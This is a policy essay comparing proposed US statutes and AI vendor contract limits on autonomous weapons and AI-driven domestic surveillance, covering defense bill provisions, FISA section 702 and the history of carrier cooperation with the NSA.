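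The law of armed conflict, which the Pentagon cannot rewrite, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. In the Pentagon's view, these duties fall on people, not machines, and no treaty requires a person to choose each target. A weapon that could reliably tell a soldier from a farmer would probably be lawful without an operator.

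This body of law also covers only armed conflict. American strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific have killed more than 200 people suspected of drug trafficking, according to Just Security, which argues that human rights law governs the strikes. The administration describes the campaign as an armed conflict.

### What the Senate committee wrote

The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Section 1647 keeps the directive's phrase about human judgment and adds another standard, "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." To meet it, a commander or operator must be able to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force; ensure that it complies with American and international law; and understand the setting where the weapon is operating.

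According to the Arms Control Association, this would mean that operators need a way to stop the weapon, a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and enough data to monitor it. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Officials would sort weapons and targeting software into two tiers according to how much human judgment each one needs, and the forces would train people to question and override the software's output. The department would also collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in an incident repository.

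The Pentagon's operational test office would be responsible for confirming that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office by two-thirds.

The draft also prohibits three uses outright: any decision by AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal force by an autonomous weapon without appropriate human judgment.

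Much of this would write existing policy into law, so the department could no longer change it by itself. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly's provision codifies the 2023 policy. The more important additions are the targeting records and the coverage of AI that helps people choose targets, which the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out. The committee still supports wider use of the technology, urging the department to "maximize uses" of it, and another section would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

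### How the bills differ

Just Security compared the five Senate bills and mentioned no waiver in those by Senators Adam Schiff and Mark Kelly. The sixth bill in the table comes from the House.

| Bill | Main limit on weapons | Exceptions | Testing and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Sorts systems by the human judgment they need | Some systems, including ones the Secretary finds "safer and more reliable" that a person continuously supervises, if Congress does not object | Throughout a system's life |
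| Schiff | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | None noted | In realistic settings with civilians present, however the Pentagon buys the system |
| Slotkin | Bans lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate judgment and supervision | The Secretary may waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" | Before a waiver, an error rate no higher than a human operator's |
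| Gillibrand | Bars most fully autonomous weapons; senior officials must approve other high-consequence uses | Congress may approve a weapon by joint resolution; defensive systems are exempt | Throughout a system's life |
| Kelly | Commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" | None noted | Design and testing that help operators understand the system |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs (House) | Human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use | Missile defense | For five years, commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source |

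The two Senate bills define autonomous weapons differently, in ways that would matter in court. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), follows the directive and, in the version published by the U.S. Congress, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention. Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" with no further human intervention or contact. Because of the "or," a missile that steers itself onto a tank chosen by a soldier might count as autonomous under Schiff's bill, though it does not under the directive. This breadth may do little harm in Schiff's bill, which also regulates semi-autonomous weapons, but a ban that used the same definition would cover missiles that armies have used for decades.

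The House bill may be too loose. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* quotes its requirement of "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop," and any one of the three is enough. One person watching fifty armed drones on a screen might satisfy the requirement without approving any targets.

Exceptions matter even more, because the bills differ in who must act to allow or stop a weapon. Under Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the Secretary can make an exception alone. Under the bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, an exempted weapon goes ahead unless Congress objects. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally had to pass a law, which the president can veto, to block an executive action. Under Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, a fully autonomous weapon stays out of use until Congress votes to allow it. Congress often does nothing, so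 Gillibrand's bill is by far the strictest.

John Ramming Chappell, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, prefers a required vote, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. The anthropologist Roberto González told the same outlet that Slotkin's ban could be meaningless without a definition of "appropriate." He also asked what penalty a soldier would face for breaking any of these laws. Michael Klare, of the Arms Control Association, thought the exceptions were strict, but said a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress.

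The committee took Slotkin's ban but dropped her waiver, which Just Security considers an improvement. The improvement may be mixed, because a secretary who needs a waiver has to claim extraordinary circumstances and make a finding about the weapon's error rate, which leaves a record. As long as "appropriate" is undefined, a secretary may be able to make the same exceptions by deciding that the level of human judgment was appropriate, without making that claim or finding.

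### Where the defense bill stands

The House version, H.R. 8800, which passed 216 to 212 on July 22, contains much less on weapons. Section 1089 requires new doctrine for unmanned autonomous systems, but the doctrine need only comply with existing safety and legal requirements. Section 1502 sets up a program for reporting AI incidents. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That scope is broad and useful, but the department would write the rules itself and could later change them.

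The full Senate has not passed the committee's bill. In July a motion to take it up failed, 50 to 46, because Democrats objected to the war in Iran. The senators who wrote the AI provisions are also Democrats. According to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026), the House also arranged to attach a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate. President Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until that bill reached him.

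On September 18 the watchdog group POGO (2026) wrote that negotiators were about to start reconciling the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's text. The outcome is still open. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists documents for the House bill but no final agreement. On October 22 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include strong limits. The compromise bill usually passes in December or January.

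Slotkin has some reason for optimism, because language normally reaches a committee's base text only when both parties accept it. In a June letter to the armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also cited Vice President JD Vance's call to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. But the House has never voted on section 1647, and negotiators can bargain it away.

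### A ship under missile attack

Warships have long carried guns and missiles that can fire automatically at incoming threats. A missile flying just above the water and detected 25 kilometers away reaches the ship in 83 seconds at 300 meters a second, or 29 seconds at 850. A crew can switch the system on, watch it and switch it off, but cannot sensibly approve each shot when several missiles arrive together.

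Every text can accommodate this case. The directive exempts supervised defenses of this kind from senior review, Gillibrand exempts defensive systems, and the House bill exempts missile defense. The Senate committee's draft needs no exemption if a sailor can stop the firing. The exemptions are harder to apply when the same equipment fires at a crewed target. An exemption for "missile defense" would not obviously cover a fast boat or a crewed aircraft, while the word "defensive" could cover almost anything near a ship. A good statute would define its exemption by the type of target, such as missiles and drones, rather than by the weapon's purpose.

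Vendor limits have little effect on the older systems, which run on radar and conventional software and contain no AI company's model. Even if they did contain one, Anthropic's exception would not apply, because it concerned weapons that take people out of the loop entirely.

### A drone that loses its link

Jamming is a main reason armies want drones that can act alone. A drone might lose its radio link while flying toward an enemy column. If the operator has already marked a particular truck, the drone can still hit it, and the directive treats the drone as semi-autonomous. If the operator has specified only "trucks in this valley," the drone must pick one itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

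Read strictly, the Senate committee's draft would make the drone turn back or land, because it requires that operators be able to supervise and stop the use of force, which nobody can do without a link. But the draft also refers to weapons "designed and employed in a manner that enables" human responsibility. The Pentagon could plausibly argue that a commander exercised that responsibility before launch by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target. The House bill would probably allow the strike if a person approved the mission. Schiff's definition mentions contact with an operator, so his bill would clearly treat this drone as autonomous, and a named commander would have to answer for it.

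The law would thus be least clear where military demand is strongest. Congress could settle the matter with one sentence. It might forbid a weapon that has lost contact with its operator from attacking a person nobody has selected, while still allowing it to attack radars or uncrewed vehicles. Or it might confine such a weapon to a small area and a short time. Investigators could check compliance with either rule more easily than with "appropriate judgment," because they could compare the drone's log with the limits its commander set. A contract could include the same sentence, but the log would belong to the Pentagon, so the vendor might not be able to check it.

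### An operator and a thousand targets

In the Iran war, the American military used software to help find and process targets. According to Just Security, the military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could process before it had the Maven targeting system. The watchdog group Airwars counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets over 40 days and called the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict."

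A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not show how long anyone looked at each target. Ten officers working at every hour of the day could have spent about 14 minutes on each, while two could have spent less than three. The number of reviewers is not public, and planners had probably prepared some of the list before the war.

A person's approval also doesn't guarantee a good decision. During that period a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error, and the latest reporting suggests that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. A rule requiring human approval would probably not have prevented that. Israeli operators reportedly often treated the output of a targeting system called Lavender as if it were a human decision.

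Most of the bills' strongest provisions do not apply when an officer has approved the target. A weapon sent against such a target is not autonomous under the directive, and the Senate committee's ban concerns only autonomous weapons. Section 1647 does cover targeting software, through its provisions on tiers, training and records. The House bill by Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs goes further by requiring a check against a non-AI source, but it is unclear whether a satellite image sorted by an AI system would count as one.

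Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum time for human review, which the Senate bills do not set. The minimum would take less staff time than commanders might fear. At five minutes a target, 1,000 targets need about 83 hours of review, which four officers on duty around the clock could finish in a day. An officer could still let the five minutes pass without thinking, and a ship's defenses would need an exemption. But a minimum would stop a commander from giving the whole list to one tired captain, and investigators could use a log to prove a breach.

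### What a law can define

Some limits rest on principle and others on how well AI performs. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Slotkin's office, argues that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making." The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons rests on principle. It covers a single act, better software would not make it obsolete, and American policy already keeps a person in that decision. Past weapons bans suggest that such a law would last.

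Killing by autonomous weapons is harder to legislate for, partly because people object to it both on principle and because of how the weapons perform. Slotkin's bill treats it as a question of performance, since it would let a secretary lift the ban in an emergency if a system makes no more errors than a human operator. Whether a system meets that standard depends on the test conditions. In early trials, Maven recognized tanks 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Suppose a newer system scores 90 percent in clear weather and still only 30 percent in snow, while analysts score 84 percent in both. If one test image in twenty shows snow, the system averages 87 percent and passes, but in a winter campaign with snow half the time, it would average 60 percent, well below the analysts.

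An error rate also combines different kinds of mistakes. Missing a tank may get a soldier killed, while firing on a bus may kill thirty passengers, yet both count equally in a single percentage. Congress can say who must set the percentages, require separate figures for attacks on civilians and for each kind of terrain and weather, and have the results sent to the defense committees. It should not write the percentages themselves into title 10, where they would soon be out of date.

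Schiff's bill comes closest to this because it requires tests with a realistic civilian presence. Just Security criticizes the proposals for giving little guidance on what a successful test should show, and says no Senate bill systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm from AI.

### What a vendor can know

Amodei's warning about reliability rests on what Anthropic knows about its own model, but a model is only one part of a weapon. Whether the weapon hits the right target also depends on the camera, the map, the fuse, the weather and the enemy's decoys, and the vendor may have no information about these. The vendor's knowledge is most useful before the sale and becomes less useful once an integrator builds the model into a larger system.

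If a limit exists because a product is unreliable, the vendor is also a poor judge of when to lift it, because the vendor earns money from military sales.

Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests a better way to use vendors' knowledge. Congress would require certification before any contract award, including a standard document that lists the tests a company has run, the system's training data, the known ways it fails and the uses it suits. The group argues that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems," because a soldier can do little about either by the time a unit receives a system. A company could then state that its model is unfit to select targets without approval. It would have no veto, but officials who wanted to use the model that way would have to overrule a written warning.

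A document that every bidder had to complete would reach further than a vendor's usage policy. Even if every leading AI lab refused to let its models guide autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could use a model trained by a specialist defense firm, or one of its own. Many such weapons may need only a small vision model that recognizes vehicles, which a capable engineering team can build without a leading lab's help. The large language models at the center of the 2026 dispute are probably more useful for planning and for sorting targets than for guiding a drone in its last few seconds of flight.

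Section 1637 of the Senate committee's draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would make vendors easier to replace. It directs the Pentagon to favor technology that works across several vendors and to buy on terms that let it move its models and data between them. This is sensible purchasing, but it would also weaken any limit that depends on a vendor being hard to replace.

### A statute, but a more specific one

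For autonomous weapons, the choice between a statute and a contract depends mostly on how widely each applies. The danger comes from what the weapon does, whoever wrote its software, so the limit has to bind the user whatever software it uses, and only a statute can do that. The Senate committee's text would bind the Pentagon whether it bought a model, trained one or used none, though it would not cover the CIA.

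A statute also has more legitimacy than a vendor's contract, and for autonomous weapons it provides more openness too. Investigators could consult targeting records and an incident repository after a strike, even if the public never saw them. A vendor has no comparable records once its model is on board a drone.

Whether a statutory limit would last is less certain. The Pentagon wants these weapons, and Congress has usually lifted bans when the armed forces asked it to. Section 1647 might survive because it allows the weapons. It calls for the military to test them, keep records and leave someone in charge, most of which the department says it already does. A flat ban would be clearer, but it would be unlikely to pass this Congress and might not last through a serious war.

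The committee's text is weak on enforcement, as González's question about penalties suggests. One remedy would be a clause that denies money to any weapon without a completed test report. Budget officers would then have a reason to stop a program before anyone used the weapon, and the Antideficiency Act would apply to officials who spent the money anyway. In principle, a vendor could respond faster by cutting off access, but it could hardly ever do this to a weapon in the field.

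The best argument for vendor limits is that they existed while Congress was still deciding what to do. Slotkin introduced her bill 18 days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, so the company's refusal may have done more to prompt legislation than to restrain any weapon. The refusal was useful for that reason, and it would be more useful if the bill became law.

Neither kind of limit is specific enough yet. Anthropic's exception depended on the phrase "fully autonomous" and the Senate's ban depends on "appropriate," and a determined official could work around either term. The duty to record how a system chose its targets may be the part of the committee's draft most worth keeping in the negotiations. It applies both to a drone and to an officer with a list of a thousand names, and it does not depend on how anyone interprets a word like "appropriate."

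## Which kind of limit suits surveillance

Congress has regulated surveillance for much longer than it has argued about autonomous weapons. Since 1968 it has relied on phone companies, and later internet companies, to help enforce the rules. A contract that allows "any lawful use" therefore incorporates a large body of surveillance law. That law strictly limits listening to Americans' calls but places few limits on buying records of where they go.

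### The law behind the word "lawful"

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means officials need a judge's warrant. Courts long held that people lose this protection for records they leave with a company, such as a bank or a phone carrier. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the government needs a warrant to make a carrier hand over seven days or more of a phone's location history. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), the Court applied the same reasoning to even a short stretch of location history in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026, since a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be revealing.

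The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 covers spying inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. To wiretap someone, an agency normally has to show the surveillance court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 109 of the act makes it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorizes.

Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes the need for a separate court order when the target is a foreigner abroad. The court approves the agencies' procedures once a year, and the agencies then direct American companies to hand over the targets' messages. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Messages that Americans send to a target end up in the database too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

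Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one that President Trump wanted, so Congress extended the law by ten days (NHPR's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026)). On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it for three years, with heavier criminal penalties for abuse and a requirement that the FBI justify in writing any searches involving Americans (ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026)). The Senate declined to take up that bill, according to The Washington Times (2026), and Congress instead extended the law by six weeks, after which it lapsed on June 12.

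Collection continued under a year of surveillance that the court had reportedly approved in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force outlast the statute. Companies must still obey them, and the court can hold a company in contempt if it defies an order to comply. The existing orders run until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing the addition of the renewal to the defense bill, and negotiators had not settled the question by November 18.

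An expiry date on a surveillance power restricts the government, whereas one on a weapons ban frees the military, as happened when the ban on anti-satellite tests ran out. When the last section 702 orders expire, the agencies will have to seek individual court orders again, so a deadlock in Congress favors privacy. The president might try to get around the deadlock by executive order. Six days before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft one, "if necessary," to fill the gap.

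Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most intelligence work that FISA does not cover, including bulk collection abroad. No court approves that work. The agencies follow their own procedures, which the attorney general signs, and any president can rewrite the order.

None of these rules clearly covers buying data. The government maintains that *Carpenter* restricts what it can force a company to hand over, not what it can buy. The military has bought data widely. Special Operations Command bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and several branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

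### Profiling a port city

Suppose an intelligence office in the Pentagon buys a year of location records for 200,000 phones in a port city. It asks a language model to write a page on each owner's home, work, worship, doctors and companions, and to flag anyone whose movements suggest contact with foreign agents. The records list an advertising number instead of a name, but a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to link to a person.

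On the government's reading, every step is lawful. The purchase needs no warrant because the seller agreed to it. FISA does not apply because nobody intercepted a message. Congress banned bulk collection in 2015, after the Section 215 affair, but only under FISA, and *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) argues that purchases undermine that ban. Executive Order 12333 requires a purpose that fits the office's mission, and looking for foreign agents is such a purpose. The Pentagon's intelligence manual treats information that anyone can buy as publicly available.

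A 2024 policy on commercial data comes closest to being an obstacle. It calls for extra care when a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or shows the "pattern of life" of more than a minimal number of them. A year of data on a city's movements surely does both. But the agency decides whether the policy's terms apply and, if so, chooses the safeguards. Once the model has flagged a resident, the FBI could search the section 702 database for that person's messages, again without a warrant.

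A court might hold that the Fourth Amendment limits such purchases. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court held that a phone company's commercial reasons for keeping location records did not cancel the customer's expectation of privacy, and a judge could reason that paying for the same records does not cancel it either. The government would answer that the Fourth Amendment limits searches, and that an agency may buy data that private firms such as hedge funds can buy. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, and residents who never learn of their profiles are unlikely to sue.

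An "any lawful use" contract would probably permit the whole project, but one with Anthropic's exception would not. The New York Times reported that the talks collapsed over a very similar use. According to the passage Scott quotes, the Pentagon wanted the company to allow analysis of "commercial bulk data on Americans, such as geolocation and web browsing data."

### What changes when reading is cheap

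During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and antiwar groups inside the United States. It kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, about 67 for each agent. If an analyst needs three hours to profile one phone's owner, profiling all the phone owners in the port city would take 600,000 hours, or about 300 people working for a year. If a model does each profile for ten cents, the total cost is $20,000. The three hours and ten cents are invented figures, but other plausible ones would give much the same comparison. The labor this kind of surveillance required, rather than any statute, used to protect most people from it.

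Most surveillance rules apply when an agency collects a record or when someone searches for one. Feldman argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) that the rules under Executive Order 12333 assume information comes in "discrete, retrievable units that can be tagged, queried, and deleted." A model trained on such records stores patterns in its weights, so there may be no separate record to delete.

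Search rules have a similar weakness. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission to query American location data five times in two and a half years, according to Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*. That number seems small if each permission covers one person or place, but permission to have a model read everything would also count as one. Section 702 defined a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications, which covers typing in an American's name. Asking a model to summarize a region's messages and mention anyone interesting is harder to classify. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models are eroding the rules that protect Americans in foreign intelligence work.

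Language models can also do things that older software could not. Earlier systems joined databases through a shared identifier, such as a phone number. Researchers have since used language models to match anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles based on what people wrote, and to identify some participants in anonymized interviews. An analyst can also start from a trait, such as being likely to attend a protest, and ask who has it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the court that powerful AI could combine millions of public camera feeds to track a whole population live.

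Some of the answers will be wrong. One study of five models found that they overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 percent. In the port city, a model that wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent owners would flag about 2,000 of them, along with perhaps a handful of real agents. An analyst who clears a real agent risks blame, so many of the 2,000 may stay on a list they cannot see.

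On the other side, Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued in 2005 that a computer sifting through data cannot by itself invade anyone's privacy, because it screens out most of the material before a person sees it. Rozenshtein allows that AI analysis of publicly available information might be just what intelligence agencies need to find real threats. Posner's argument fits a filter that discards 199,000 records unread, but it applies poorly to the port city, where the model writes a page on everyone and an official can open any page later.

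### Why phone companies have to ask for paperwork

From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without warrants. After a Senate investigation exposed this, Congress wrote FISA so that companies could also face consequences for helping with illegal surveillance.

Three laws now set most of these limits. The Wiretap Act of 1968, as Congress amended it alongside FISA, lets a phone company help with a wiretap if it receives a court order, or a written certification from the attorney general or certain other officials that the law does not require one. FISA lets people sue for at least $1,000 if the government surveilled them illegally. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from giving the government customers' messages or records without legal process, with exceptions such as emergencies,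 and also sets minimum damages of $1,000 per person.

These duties enforce the limit before a breach. The government needs the company's help, and the company's lawyer can refuse to hand over data without the required order, so no one has to discover a secret program, win standing or wait for a trial. The damages give the lawyer a reason to refuse, since a carrier that gave away the records of 10 million customers could in theory owe $10 billion.

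The Stored Communications Act stops phone and internet companies from giving records to the government, but it does not itself stop them from giving records to private buyers. It also does not cover data brokers or most app makers. This gap explains the market in data, because a broker can sell an agency records that a phone company could disclose only under legal process.

### The warrantless wiretaps and Qwest

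In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without court orders when it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. FISA required court orders for much of this surveillance, but government lawyers argued that the president's war powers and Congress's vote to use force after the September 11 attacks overrode the statute. The NSA also collected phone records in bulk under the same secret authorization, and later did so under Section 215.

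The program needed the carriers' cooperation, and most of those the NSA relied on gave it. The Senate Intelligence Committee later reported that the companies received regular letters stating that the president had authorized the work. All but one of the letters added that the attorney general had found it lawful. The exception came in March 2004, when the Justice Department would not endorse the program and the White House counsel vouched for it instead. The Wiretap Act does not list the White House counsel among the officials whose certification protects a company.

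Qwest, a carrier based in Denver, refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. According to a 2006 account in USA Today, Qwest's lawyers asked the agency to take the request to the surveillance court. The agency declined to do that or to supply a letter from the attorney general's office, and it suggested that refusing might hurt Qwest's chances of classified work. Qwest broke off the talks in 2004. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed, while defending himself against insider trading charges, that the NSA had already dropped Qwest from a contract because he turned down an earlier request in February 2001. A jury convicted him in 2007 without hearing this claim, so no court ever tested it.

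The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. The next month the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T, relying partly on Mark Klein, a retired technician who described a locked room in San Francisco that received copies of internet traffic. Dozens of similar suits followed. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the AT&T case, holding that no reasonable company could have thought the alleged dragnet legal.

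Congress then gave the carriers immunity through the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, which also created section 702. The act required courts to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written assurance of legality between September 2001 and January 2007. Supporters said that the companies had helped in good faith during an emergency and that suits would discourage others from helping. Opponents replied that the suits were the best remaining chance of a ruling on the program. An amendment to remove the immunity failed in the Senate, 66 to 32, and the bill passed 69 to 28. Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the dismissals in 2011.

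The carriers that broke the rules paid no damages, and Qwest, which insisted on following the rules, may have lost business. That is a poor result for a system that depends on companies to refuse unlawful requests. The duties still had some effect. Qwest's customers' records stayed out of the NSA's hands, at least by that route, and the other carriers' fear of the suits led Congress to act. The 2008 act also replaced informal letters with formal directives that a company can contest in the surveillance court.

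Yahoo refused a directive under a short-lived 2007 law that preceded section 702. The government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost its challenge in secret in 2008. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, shortly before section 702 lapsed in June 2026, some lawmakers worried that companies might respond to the lapse by going to court and stop supplying data in the meantime. Advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

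### Surveillance intermediaries

Rozenshtein studied companies in this position long before he wrote about Anthropic. In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, a 2018 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, he argued that firms such as Apple, Google and Facebook limit government spying because the government depends on them for data. They insist on legal process, litigate, lobby and stir up public opinion. They also design products that are hard to search, such as the encrypted iPhone that the FBI could not open after the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. In his view, this resistance strengthens Congress and the courts, because a company that fights an order brings a judge into a decision that officials would rather make alone.

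He also saw a danger in a company redesigning its product so that no warrant can succeed, because that overrides what the public has decided. Going to court, in his view, helps the public govern surveillance. He applies the same distinction to military AI.

Other scholars trust the companies less. Jon Michaels, in a 2008 article on the Bush program, warned that officials use informal deals with companies to avoid the oversight that formal requests would trigger. Avidan Cover argued in 2015 that technology companies are poor stand-ins for the people whose privacy is at stake, because the interests of the two groups only sometimes overlap. The telephone carriers are good evidence for both critics. Rozenshtein's examples mostly postdate the Snowden leaks of 2013, when foreign customers were threatening to leave American services and companies had a commercial reason to resist the NSA.

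An AI vendor is a weaker check than any of these companies. Google holds its users' data, so its refusal keeps the data from the government. In the port city, the government already has the data, and the vendor supplies only the model that reads it. The vendor's customer is the agency, not the people in the records. If the vendor refuses, the agency can load the same records into another model, including one it downloads for free and runs on its own machines.

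A vendor also chooses which surveillance to object to. Anthropic fought over purchased data but was reportedly willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA. Restore the Fourth objects in *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* that this material includes Americans' messages. Congress has argued for years about searches of those messages, which Anthropic's exception would have left unrestricted.

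### What Congress has in front of it

Two kinds of bill are relevant to the port city. Some would restrict how the Pentagon uses AI, and others would restrict the data that any federal agency can buy or search.

| Proposal | Effect on surveillance | Whom it would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defense bill, based on Coons and Reed | Prohibits certain domestic surveillance with AI | The Pentagon | Committee text, in negotiation |
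| Other Senate Democrats' AI bills | More specific protections | The Pentagon | Introduced |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Bars buying certain sensitive data that officials would need a warrant to demand | Federal agencies | Passed the House in 2024; the Senate did not take it up |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Closes the gaps for purchased data and for warrantless searches of section 702 data | Federal agencies | Pending |

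According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Vagueness matters more for surveillance than for weapons. The phrase "appropriate human judgment" is vague, but the Pentagon accepts that a drone is a weapon, while it disputes that buying a city's location records is surveillance. If a ban leaves "surveillance" undefined, the Pentagon could apply its own definition and find that the ban forbids nothing the department now does. A useful provision would name purchased data and cover analysis as well as collection.

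Even a well-drafted section of the defense bill would bind only the Pentagon. Just Security identifies the departments of Homeland Security and Justice as the main agencies that the administration has turned against its domestic opponents, and both could buy the same records and use the same models. The data bills would cover both departments, and they need no definition of AI because an agency that cannot buy the records cannot run a model on them.

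Support for such limits crosses party lines. In the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, the conservative analyst John Peluso warns that officials could use AI and purchased data to assemble what is in effect a national gun registry. He would limit which data can be sold, though he accepts that the government has legitimate uses for much of it.

### A statute that gives companies duties

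The phone laws suggest a third design, besides a statute that binds only agencies and a limit that a vendor writes for itself. An invented version might run:

> No federal agency may buy location records of people in the United States, or use an automated system to profile them from records it holds, without a court order naming the person or a narrow group. No company may sell such records to an agency, or run such a system for one, unless the agency has shown the company the order. An agency may not penalize a company for asking to see the order.

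| | Statute binding agencies only | Vendor's own limit | Statute that also binds companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | Until Congress changes it | Until the contract ends or the agency switches | Until Congress changes it or forgives a breach |
| Enforcement | Agency lawyers and the surveillance court | The vendor, if it hosts the model | Also any company asked to help, before data moves |
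| Openness | Whatever reports the law requires | Whatever the vendor can see and say | Reports, plus companies that know what officials requested |
| Legitimacy | Congress votes | The vendor's owners decide | Congress votes |
| Reach | Every agency it names, with any model | One company's product | The same agencies, and every seller |

The third design fits surveillance best because it would be easier to enforce. Nobody in the port city would know about the profiles, so a rule that depends on victims or on the agency's own reports would often fail. A data broker would know, because it has to deliver the records. Like Qwest, it could ask for the order before handing anything over. When Qwest's lawyers refused, they could point to an act of Congress, while Anthropic could point only to its own terms. The last sentence of the invented text matters because, under the D.C. Circuit's reading,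 a vendor that blocks a use can become a supply chain risk.

The broker would do more of the enforcing than the AI vendor. A vendor that hosts its model could ask for the order and notice a request for 200,000 profiles, but one whose model runs on a classified network would not see the requests. That vendor would have to meet its duty by technical means, such as building a log into the system for the surveillance court to inspect. If an agency trained its own model, no vendor would be involved, but the first sentence of the text would still bind the agency.

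Openness would improve if the law also required a public count. Section 702 offers a model. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. People dispute whether the remaining searches should need a warrant, but they know how many there are. No comparable figure exists for purchased data. POGO's *Federal Acquisition of Commercially Available Information* reports that the inspector general at Homeland Security found systemic failures to follow the department's own rules on buying technology.

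Intelligence officials would object that a court order for each person or small group comes too late when they do not yet know whom they are looking for. That is a fair objection when they are trying to find an unknown spy. FISA partly addresses it by letting the attorney general approve urgent surveillance and apply to the court within seven days, and a new law could do the same. Congress would still have to decide whether finding a few agents justifies profiling everyone in the city. It might allow such profiling on the streets around a naval base but not across a whole city, and it can write that distinction into the law.

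Requiring companies to check for an order costs a large carrier little, but it might drive small brokers out of business or offshore. Some members of Congress would consider that a benefit.

The 2008 immunity remains the strongest reason to doubt statutory limits. A later Congress could give the brokers and the AI vendors the same immunity it gave the phone companies, and a president could again claim that the Constitution lets him ignore the statute. But Congress granted that immunity by recorded votes, two and a half years after the press exposed the program, while the Pentagon only had to change suppliers to get around Anthropic's limit on surveillance.
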